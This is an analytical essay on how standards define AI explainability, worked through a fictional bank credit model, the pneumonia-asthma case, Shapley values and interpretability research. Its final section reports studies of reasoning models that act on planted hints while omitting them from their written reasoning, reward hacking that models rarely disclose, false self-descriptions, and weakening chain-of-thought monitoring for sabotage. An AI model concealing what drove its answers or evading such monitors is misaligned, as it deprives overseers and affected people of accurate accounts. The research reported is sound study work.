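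The 2025 ISO/IEC specification is harder to apply to the false letter because it also accepts justifications, which need not describe what affected the system. An assessor has to read three linked definitions to find that the letter is not a justification either. A justification has to identify causes, which the March 2025 draft defines as circumstances that can lead to a given decision, meaning one that the AI system produces. Length of employment cannot lead this system to any decision, so the letter would not qualify even if the bank's written policy also allowed loan officers to refuse people in new jobs.

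The German definition has a different gap, because it requires only that a human *can* understand the factors. The bank's system therefore counts as explainable once its engineers understand the formula, even if every refused applicant receives the false letter. The ISO/IEC vocabulary can be read similarly. NIST's wording is harder to evade, because the Explanation Accuracy principle applies to the explanation itself.

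### Where the other documents put knowledge limits

Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary and the German glossary, a failure like the approval would most likely count as a problem of reliability or robustness. The vocabulary's table of contents lists separate clauses on robustness, reliability and explainability. An earlier ISO/IEC overview of trustworthiness (2020) covers the evaluation of explanations under explainability and discusses reliability, resilience and robustness elsewhere. DIN and DKE's glossary has separate entries for robustness and dependability, and defines dependability as the ability to execute "in the required manner and at the required time".

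A bank would still have trouble knowing which heading to look under for the relevant requirement. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) places generalizability, roughly how well a system copes with cases it has not seen, under reliability and links robustness to adversarial conditions. That would make the approval a reliability problem. ISO/IEC's own documents differ on how reliability and robustness relate. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), a draft quality model for AI put robustness under reliability, while the 2020 overview and a draft of the vocabulary did the reverse. The published quality model kept robustness under reliability, according to a standard on the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023).

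Moving knowledge limits to another heading also changes what the system has to do. DIN and DKE define robustness as the ability of a system to fulfil its function "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this means a robust scoring system would produce a sound score for an income of 2,000, whereas the Knowledge Limits principle requires the system not to score that application. The bank could make its model more robust by training it on wealthier customers, but the new data would also cover a limited range of incomes, and the bank would still need a rule for applications outside it.

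### Does Knowledge Limits belong to explainability?

One can object that Knowledge Limits has nothing to do with explanation. The approval came with a clear and correct account of how the system reached its score. The decision was wrong, but NIST separates explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. If a wrong decision with an accurate explanation doesn't violate the Explanation Accuracy principle, it is odd that it can make the system less explainable under another.

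Some of NIST's text supports this objection. Phillips and colleagues list reliability and robustness as characteristics of trustworthy AI separate from explainability. They write that the principles "do not pertain to the system's usage during deployment", but a rule about when a system may operate surely concerns its usage. They also cite 2011 guidance from the US Federal Reserve that lists using a model incorrectly or beyond its limits as one of the two main sources of model risk. Banks therefore already had a name for this problem that did not depend on explainability.

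Phillips and colleagues include the principle because the other three assume that a system is operating within its scope. In the loan example, the weight of 0.5 points per thousand euros summarizes how people with incomes up to 150 repaid their loans. The statement "your income raised your score" is still arithmetically correct for an income of 2,000, but it suggests that the bank has evidence about such incomes when it has none. The explanation may therefore make a loan officer trust the approval more.

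They also argue that declining to answer can explain something, and call the bird program's reply to the picture of an apple "both an answer and an explanation". The bank's system could similarly report that the income is outside the range its developers planned for and that a loan officer will decide. The applicant would learn why he had no score, and might notice the typing error.

British guidance offers some support for this view. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes "safety and performance" among six main types of explanation. In the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, this type covers the steps an organization takes to maximize the accuracy, reliability, security and robustness of its system. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook that uses a recruitment tool as its example, adds that people may want to know how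 accurate the output was in their particular case. For the approval, nobody knows how accurate the output was, because no one in the data had a comparable income.

Much of the disagreement arises because NIST describes two different duties under one name. In the formal wording, a system "only operates" within its limits. Phillips and colleagues discuss the principle in terms of identifying and declaring those limits, and in their conclusion they say the system "expresses" them. A system can do one without the other. Software that silently discards the application stays within its limits, but the applicant learns nothing. If the software instead approves the loan with the warning "no past customer earned more than 150", it breaks the formal rule, but the warning gives the loan officer the most important fact about the score.

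The objection therefore holds for refraining, which is a safety control and fits better under reliability, but not for declaring. Whether the model had any relevant data is part of the reason to accept or doubt its output, so an explanation that leaves this out is seriously incomplete. A definition of explainability should require systems to declare their limits, even if another standard governs when they must stop.

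Phillips and colleagues note that declaring a system's limits can expose its inner workings. If the bank announces that incomes above 150 go to a loan officer, a dishonest applicant may claim to earn 149. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the exact limit to its staff and telling the applicant only that his income is outside the usual range.

### The case for a shorter definition

Other critics might say that NIST asks for too much. A committee can agree on one sentence more easily than on four principles, and a bank can copy one sentence into a contract. The German roadmap's use of an ISO/IEC draft shows that a short definition can spread, and a shared vocabulary lets buyers compare products. A definition based on factors is also close to one account of what the law requires. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) quotes a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and others, who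 wrote that a legal explanation concerns how certain factors led to the outcome in a specific situation and does not require "knowing the flow of bits" through the system.

Two assessors can both follow the short definition in the ISO/IEC vocabulary and still disagree about the short letter. One compares the applicant with somebody who has no debt and no missed payments, and finds that the letter names the important factors. The other compares her with the typical approved customer, and finds that the most important factor is missing. Both would have to rerun the system to catch the false letter, and neither would have grounds under this definition to object to the approval.

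Committees can agree on the short definition partly because it leaves these questions open. They still don't fully agree, because ISO/IEC used "reasons" instead of "factors" in the 2025 specification.

NIST's longer list doesn't settle these questions either, because it has no pass marks and no measure for Knowledge Limits. But it does show what kind of problem the bank has. If applicants can't follow the formula, the bank needs to rewrite its letters. The false letter points to a fault in whatever produces the reasons, and the approval points to a missing check on the inputs. The short definitions show only that the false letter fails, and the approval passes under them.

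A standard could keep the short definition and list the checks separately. Leue and colleagues do something similar when, before adding correctness to their final definition, they set out nine requirements that support explainability, including correctness, timing and scope. For the bank, the checks could include changing the stated factor and rerunning the application, asking applicants to predict the result for a slightly different case, and comparing each input with the range of the training data. The nine requirements don't explicitly include anything like this range check, so a system could probably meet them all and still approve the applicant with a score of 988.

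## Why causality may be replaced by transparency for complex neural networks

The German specification of August 2026 (Meyer-Vitali et al.) lists causality among the matters that transparency addresses, whereas NIST's principles do not mention causes. A bank that uses a large neural network may be unable to say what caused a refusal, because nobody can trace the decision through millions of parameters to a cause the applicant would understand. The bank might offer transparency instead, by disclosing the network's data, design, tests and limits.

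The German list does not support the bank, because putting causality under transparency adds to what the bank should provide. The merits of the offer depend on which causes the applicant wants to know about.

A cause in the model is an input or internal part that, if changed, changes the model's output, while a cause in the world is a factor that, if changed, would change the real outcome the model predicts. Even in the fictional bank's simple formula, an input can be a cause in the model without being a cause in the world. Suppose the refused applicant borrows 30,000 euros from her brother to pay off part of her recorded debt. Her debt figure falls from 50 to 20, her score rises from 18 to 30, and the bank approves the loan. She still owes the same total, so she is probably no more likely to repay.

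### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers nevertheless considered the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression.

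The worry began when another method the team was testing, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, reports that the team asked the doctors about the rule. The doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, or even intensive care. They also tend to pay more attention to their breathing, so they seek help sooner.

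Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care, that 20 in 100 would die if sent home, and that 10 in 100 other patients die under ordinary care. A model trained on the hospital's records rates asthmatics at half the risk of other patients, which is correct only while they continue to receive intensive care. If the hospital uses this rating to decide whom to send home, the asthmatics it sends home lose that care, and their death rate rises from 5 to 20 in 100.

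If a doctor asked why an asthmatic patient had a low risk score, "because she has asthma" would correctly explain the model's output, since deleting asthma from her file would raise the predicted risk. The answer would satisfy NIST's Explanation Accuracy principle, but a doctor who took it as a statement about pneumonia could make a fatal mistake.

The hospital needs to know what would happen to this patient at home. To learn that from records, researchers have to compare patients who received different care but were alike in everything else that affects both care and survival. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) describes the general requirement as finding a set of variables that, when held fixed, removes all such confounding. The paper adds that methods for measuring an input's influence have moved away from this causal idea of a good explanation. Even the right set of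 variables might not have been enough for the pneumonia records, because if most asthmatics went to hospital, there were few at home to compare them with. An experiment would have solved this, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care at random to get better data.

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* also treats simple models such as decision trees as causally explainable. That is true of causes within the model, but the asthma rule was very simple and still wrong about how asthma affects people.

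The team knew several ways to repair the networks for asthma, such as removing that input or retraining without asthmatic patients. It rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and done well, and a network could have learned to keep them out of hospital without anyone noticing. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could fix it by changing one weight.

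Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used an additive model, which reads a value for each input off that input's own curve and adds the values up. The model had a term for each of the 46 inputs and ten more for pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model was only slightly less accurate than they were.

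The asthma pattern came back, and this time the researchers could delete or redraw the term. They also became suspicious of the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Both appeared to lower the risk, possibly because those patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate curve was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found no recorded rates in that range, apparently because hospitals had entered every normal rate as 0.

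Inspecting the readable model showed the researchers where to look, but not why asthmatics survived. Doctors could explain this because they knew how hospitals treat people with asthma. A good description of the data can pass on some of this knowledge. A note that most asthmatics in the records went to intensive care would be a useful warning about any model trained on those records, however opaque. Disclosure about the data therefore provides evidence about causes in the world that nobody could get by inspecting the model. But somebody has to think of writing the note, and in the 1990s the question came up only because the researchers noticed a strange rule in the model.

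### A network with one unit

Causes in the model seem easier to establish, because anyone with access can change an input and run the model again. Yet people can disagree about them even for a network with a single unit:

y = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The unit adds its two inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 makes the output 0, so each input seems to have caused the whole output. The two contributions then add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

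Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, avoid this double counting. Both inputs start at 0 and are switched on one at a time. If x1 goes first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 1 when x2 follows, so x2 gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x1 gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, an input that never changes anything gets nothing, and if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. These conditions are reasonable for dividing a payoff, but it is less clear that they are what an applicant needs from an explanation.

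Suppose x1 stands for heavy debts, x2 for missed payments, and an output of 1 for a refusal. The network above refuses only people who have both problems. A second network, y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), refuses anyone who has at least one. Both networks refuse an applicant who has both problems. She can reverse the first network's decision by fixing one problem, but she has to fix both to reverse the second's. Testing one change at a time in the second network would therefore suggest that neither problem caused the refusal. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both networks, so although they divide the responsibility fairly, they don't show whether she has to fix one problem or both.

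Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation. The method needs the model's output for every subset of inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each new input. Two inputs have 4 subsets, while 20 inputs have 1,048,576. With 300 inputs, there are more subsets than atoms in the observable universe. In practice, engineers estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be added. A thousand orders of 20 inputs take about 20,000 runs, which is little work for a small scoring model.

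Another problem is that networks can give the same answers through different internal causes. The formula y = x1 − max(0, x1 − x2) gives the same answers as the first network whenever each input is 0 or 1. But when both inputs are 1, its unit outputs 0 and the result comes straight from x1. Forcing the unit's output to 0 therefore changes nothing, while doing so in the first network lowers the result from 1 to 0.

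*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, describes implementation invariance, the requirement that a method assign the same credit to the inputs of any two networks that always give the same outputs. This makes sense for a loan applicant, who doesn't care how the bank's network calculates its output. An engineer looking for a faulty part would need to know how the networks differ internally, which a method that meets this requirement doesn't show.

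The second roadmap from DIN and DKE calls for reference datasets to test explanation methods, built so that the correct explanation is known in advance. It warns that without them, the use of explanation methods in quality assurance remains unclear. Even the one-unit network, which is about as well understood as a test case can be, allows two defensible answers (1 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5). The designers of a benchmark would therefore have to define "cause" before they could judge an explanation wrong.

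### The case for disclosure

Every output of a neural network follows from its inputs and parameters by arithmetic, so the causal chain exists and the bank could print it, but it would be too long to check by hand. Google's comments to NIST give the example of a language model with 175 billion parameters. Such a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A person checking one operation per second would need about 11,000 years per token. A credit model is far smaller, but Mittelstadt describes models with millions of features that depend on each other in complex ways, and considers it extremely challenging to convey this in a way people can understand.

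Any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of the causal chain, so someone has to decide which parts mattered. The methods for deciding this are not well tested. DIN and DKE see a large gap between the legal demand for explainability and what published methods deliver, and describe attempts to validate the methods as often "qualitative, subjective, and circular". A bank that sends an applicant such an explanation may be giving a plausible account that doesn't reflect how the decision was made.

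A neural network's data, design, tests and limits are easier to check than the reason for a single decision. A bank can disclose which past loans it used, how often the network was wrong, and which incomes were missing from the data, and an auditor can compare these statements with the records. An expert interviewed by VDE (2022) said that, with a large number of credit scoring decisions, it is possible to show statistically that a system favors or disadvantages certain groups, or that it decides better than a human would. Finding out why it refused one particular person is much harder, according to the expert, who wasn't sure that explainability in a neural network was achievable at all.

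Doctors can use a drug without knowing its mechanism if a randomized trial shows that it causes patients to get better. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it works, because they could see that it did. A description of a network's training data doesn't tell a bank what effect using the network has. The closest equivalent to a drug trial would be to assign loan applications at random to the network or to loan officers and compare the results. This would be strong evidence about the lending system as a whole, but it wouldn't explain any single refusal.

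The case for disclosure also depends on what transparency means. In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), explainability concerns how a model makes decisions, while transparency means disclosing information about the system's whole life cycle. The bank's offer is coherent under these definitions. Héder, however, describes transparency as a feature that "affords human understanding and intellectual oversight", which the bank says it cannot provide. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports a view that algorithmic transparency is impossible for neural networks, because experts cannot understand how the networks reach their conclusions or prove that they will work on new cases. Meyer-Vitali and colleagues also acknowledge that transparency can be challenging for many current systems because they are complex and inherently opaque.

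A rule that accepted transparency in place of causal explanations would therefore need to specify what must be disclosed. The criteria that Genovesi and colleagues used to compare documents would help, because they distinguish between disclosing code and design, disclosing learned parameters, and explaining a particular output. The bank is offering to disclose its code and design but asking not to have to explain particular outputs.

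The most serious weakness in the case is that the length of the chain justifies only leaving out a description of the steps between input and output. The bank can still find out whether a particular input made the difference by changing it and running the network once more, whether the network has a hundred parameters or a hundred billion. With 20 inputs, testing one chosen change to each input alone and to each pair together takes 210 runs. For the network that refuses people with either problem, testing pairs would show that the applicant has to fix both. The bank can therefore tell her about some causes in the model without understanding how the model works.

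This approach is limited because some changes are impossible in real life, such as making an applicant younger, and others produce combinations that no real applicant has. The inputs must also mean something to people, as debt and income do. If a network reads scanned bank statements, changing one pixel at a time would reveal very little.

### Tracing the steps inside

Researchers have made some progress on the internal steps as well. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., Anthropic, March 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using units that are easier to interpret, called features. Many features respond to a recognizable idea, such as Texas or capital cities. For a given prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph, which shows the active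 features and how strongly each one influenced later features and the final answer.

One prompt was a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph is only a hypothesis because it comes from an imitation of the model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step was a cause of the model's answer. The test is of the same kind as changing an applicant's debt and running the network again, except that the change is made inside the network.

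Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only part of what the model did. They also did not explain how the model selected which earlier words to draw on, because the method takes that selection as given. The researchers warn that the cases they present are successes and don't represent typical results.

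A success rate of a quarter is too low to support a legal duty to explain every refusal. If the same rate applied to the bank, three of every four refused applicants would have no traced explanation, and applicants could not know in advance whether they would get one. The rate also depends on what the researchers found satisfying, on the prompts they picked, and on one method applied to one model in 2025. But the result shows that the internal steps of a large network can sometimes be understood. A rule that permanently excused complex networks would remove a reason to improve such methods. It would be better to excuse only the steps that the bank has tried and failed to trace.

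### Several explanations for one network

Tracing assumes there is one correct simplified account to find. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training very small networks on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to search systematically through the possible explanations.

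They tried two common strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behavior, and then works out what the circuit computes. Several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and the same circuit could have more than one interpretation. The second starts with a candidate algorithm, looks for parts of the network that match its steps, and then alters those parts to check the match. Different algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

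This seems to help the bank, which could argue that nobody can demand "the" cause of a refusal if several incompatible accounts pass the same tests. The bank could also abuse the result by choosing the account that suits it best. Suppose one account of its network describes a check on income and another a check on the applicant's district. If both pass, the bank will prefer to publish the first.

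Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, or whether it is enough that people can use it to predict and control the network. For the applicant, prediction and control are most of what matters. The disagreement is also about simplified accounts of a network's internals, not about the effects of single changes to its inputs. Two researchers with rival accounts will still see the same score when they remove the missed payments and run the network again. The experiments don't establish how often the problem occurs in large networks trained on many tasks. The behavior of such networks is more constrained, which could rule out some explanations, but they also have many more parts in which to find one.

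### Rudin's alternative

Rudin would ask why the bank chose a network with such a long chain. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and an applicant cannot know whether hers is that case.

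Rudin also disputes that complex models are generally more accurate when the data are well organized and the inputs are meaningful. For example, COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, draws on more than a hundred pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. A short list of rules using only age, sex and number of prior offenses predicts arrests about as accurately. The additive model of pneumonia risk supports the same argument, because it was close to the neural networks in accuracy and the researchers could correct it by hand.

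According to Rudin, companies have an incentive to prefer black boxes because they can charge for a model that nobody else can see. Letting only complex networks replace causality with transparency could strengthen this incentive. A bank that used ten readable rules would have to give every refused applicant a reason, while a competitor that chose a huge, less understandable network would have the lighter duty of publishing a technical file.

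Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. That report is a form of transparency, and probably the most useful disclosure a bank could make here. If the network is right in 86% of cases and a rule list in 85%, the bank would have to justify giving up readable reasons for one percentage point of accuracy.

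The argument is weaker for images, sound and free text, where single inputs have no meaning of their own and large networks have been much more successful than short lists of rules. Rudin works on interpretable networks for images, but they take more effort to build. A self-interpretable model also doesn't establish what causes what in the world, as the asthma rule showed, but it has the advantage that somebody may notice such a mistake.

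### What the applicant loses

The table compares an accurate reason for one refusal with disclosure of the network's data, design, tests and limits.

| Problem | An accurate reason for the refusal | Disclosure about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Her file includes a loan she has already repaid | She can see the mistake if the reason mentions the loan | She cannot see it |
| She wants to know what to change | Helpful if it gives a change that would reverse the decision | Little help |
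| The network treats people from her district worse | Hard to detect from one case | Visible if the bank publishes results by district |
| Her income is outside the range of the training data | Hidden unless the explanation declares it | Visible if the bank publishes the range |
| A pattern reflects how people were treated in the past, as with asthma | Shows the pattern but not why it misleads | Visible if the bank describes how the data arose |

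Disclosure helps more with the last three problems, which concern the system as a whole and which an auditor or regulator can act on. It hardly helps the applicant with the first two, which are her own. If a bank provides only disclosure, she has to rely on somebody else to read the file and act for her, and no general test will reveal the loan she repaid last spring. She is also less able to hold the bank to account, because it is hard to dispute a decision without knowing its basis.

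Explaining a system's outputs does not replace disclosing how the system was built. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives the example of a product that is highly explainable but not transparent. The product marks the areas of a tissue image that influenced a diagnosis, but the company withholds the network's design and the makeup of the patient groups used to train and validate it. A hospital could look at a heat map for every patient and still not know whether the network was trained on data from similar patients.

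It also proposes judging transparency by whether the disclosed information is sufficient, accessible and verifiable for the system's intended use and level of risk. The bank's offer would often not be sufficient. Meyer-Vitali and colleagues write that transparency is not an end in itself and should let people make informed decisions about a system and its outcomes. A technical file can help a bank decide whether to buy the network, but it can't help the applicant decide whether to complain, pay off a debt or apply elsewhere.

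It is easier to defend replacing only part of the causal explanation with transparency. The bank could leave its network's internal steps unexplained if it discloses the data, tests and limits, and reports how well a simpler model would have done. It should still rerun each refused application with changed inputs and tell the applicant which changes would have reversed the decision. This takes little effort, and the network's complexity does not justify skipping it.

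Replacing causal explanation with transparency is much harder to accept when the inputs are images or long documents. Changing such inputs one piece at a time explains little, and an interpretable model may perform much worse. In these cases, disclosure may be all the developer can honestly offer, and the person affected would lose the most. If the decision is serious and a mistake in the individual case would be hard to detect without a causal explanation, that is a reason to have a person decide, with the network's output as one piece of evidence.

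## Whether a language model's written reasoning counts as an explanation

Some neural networks seem to supply their own explanations. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. If a bank gave such a model the refused applicant's file, the model might write several paragraphs about her income, debts and missed payments before recommending a refusal. The bank could send her those paragraphs almost unedited.

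Written steps help a language model because it produces text one token at a time, and everything written so far becomes input for the next token. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. A typical model writes that the squares of these sides add up to 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. Developers strengthen this tendency to write out steps with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and an algorithm adjusts its parameters toward the kinds of text that ended in correct answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, this training doesn't check whether the steps describe how the model reached it.

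The text seems to fit the 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary very well, under which the system itself must express the important factors in terms that people understand. It also satisfies NIST's Explanation principle, since the system delivers reasons, and usually the Meaningful principle, since the reasons are in ordinary language. Length can be a problem. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable parameters and found that the median length of their reasoning ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. An applicant might well stop reading the longer ones before the end.

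Many researchers already treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the text as an account of what the model computes. These 217 papers depend on the text meeting NIST's remaining requirement for explanations, that they correctly reflect why the system produced its output.

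### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models argued for that answer in detail.

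Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of hints in questions from MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. In such tests, a model answers each question once without the hint and once with it. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the researchers count the hint as used and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

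According to Young, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning isn't necessarily more complete. The percentages cover only the questions on which a hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that three quarters of Claude's reasoning is false.

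Chen and colleagues also tried further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It made the models mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon leveled off. In another experiment, training made the models use hints more often as a shortcut to the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. The models mentioned these shortcuts less than 2% of the time.

A bank could run the same test. Suppose the applicant's file contains a note from a senior loan officer recommending refusal. The model recommends refusing her and writes two paragraphs about her debts, but it recommends approval when the bank removes the note. The note changed the recommendation, and she could not learn that from the two paragraphs.

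Young used the same six kinds of hints, with his own wording, on 498 questions. The hinted answer was always wrong. The table shows how often, across all 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer.

| Hint | What Young added | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
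| Metadata | Tags that look like an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | This answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | No text; the hinted answer is always option A | Too few cases |

The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most likely to appear in a loan file, which may well contain an earlier decision or a senior colleague's opinion.

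In Young's study, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since then, and that his criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader. The criterion clearly affects the rate, because marking the same 10,276 cases a second way gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. A standard that required a minimum rate would therefore also have to specify how to mark the answers.

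It would also have to specify which text counts. A reasoning model writes its steps and then a shorter answer, and a bank might send an applicant only the answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgment, but short answers leave out many things, and a keyword search can't show why the acknowledgment is missing. Either way, an applicant who receives only the answer gets the less accurate text.

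Models can also give inaccurate reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in ordinary use. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when asked the reverse, and use a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments is probably not the reason for the answer. Reasoning models gave unfaithful explanations less often than other models, but still gave some.

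### Incomplete or untrue?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as false. Any readable text must leave out most of what happens inside a network, so omitting the hint doesn't prove that the rest of the account is wrong.

They reproduced the usual result on three small models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then ran other tests on these cases. One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed something. The answer changed in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one setting. Another test made the model unlearn a single step of its reasoning. For one model, in at least half of the cases where this test could be run,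 there was a step whose removal changed the answer.

The researchers also had the models answer the same question many times. When the hint came from a professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. The other two stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual marks the extra attempts made little difference. Even a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would be enough to produce the 90% figure. Repeated runs could help an auditor who can run the model 16 times, but they don't help the applicant, who receives only one letter.

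Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful account can leave out a lot, but they require it to disclose the critical causes. Its steps must also be relevant to the answer, and the answer must depend on them. In the triangle example, suppose the question includes the false statement that the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model works out the third side correctly, then copies 32 into its last line without mentioning where the number came from. Nearly every step is true, but the answer came from the false statement in the question rather than from those steps.

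Barez and colleagues' fourth criterion is that the reasoning be logically sound. This doesn't belong in a test of an explanation's accuracy, because an exact record of a bad argument is still accurate. They partly concede this by saying that soundness is not strictly required, but they still list it among conditions that are "jointly necessary".

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omissions differ from errors, but the size of the omission matters. If a refusal letter leaves out the note that reversed the decision, the applicant will think her debts were enough to refuse her, although the model recommended approval with the same debts when the note was absent.

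Some accounts are untrue, not just incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite a case that researchers found with attribution graphs, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorized patterns for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

### When a task needs the written steps

A model given a hint to a hard question can copy the hinted option without any calculation, so it can write almost anything before it answers. But if a problem is too hard to solve without notes, the model needs the text to reach its answer. It can perform only a limited number of successive steps before each token, so it has to pass the intermediate results of a longer calculation through the text. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues, of the evaluation organization METR, summed up this view in the title of a 2025 post, *CoT May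 Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

Most of the evidence for treating written reasoning as an explanation comes from monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI researchers report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading the chain of thought works better than watching actions alone, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. In one pair of tests in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for sabotage in records of AI agents' work. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of the sabotage from the actions alone and 99% when it could also read the agents' reasoning.

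This is good evidence that the text contains useful information, but a monitor needs less from it than an applicant does. The monitor only has to find a sign of trouble in thousands of tokens, even if the text is wrong about much else. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend the method but call it imperfect and possibly fragile.

The argument also covers fewer tasks as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes.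 The best earlier model in the tests reached about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The independent testers who ran the sabotage tests got a similar result in September 2026. They told GPT-6 Astra to give its final answer as the first token and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning. It got 77% of competition mathematics problems right, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. They estimate that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, up from about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because the model got nearly everything right on 10 of their 37 benchmarks, and they had to assume that it would score zero on 10 imaginary harder ones. Without that assumption, the estimate for short-answer tasks rises to two and a half hours.

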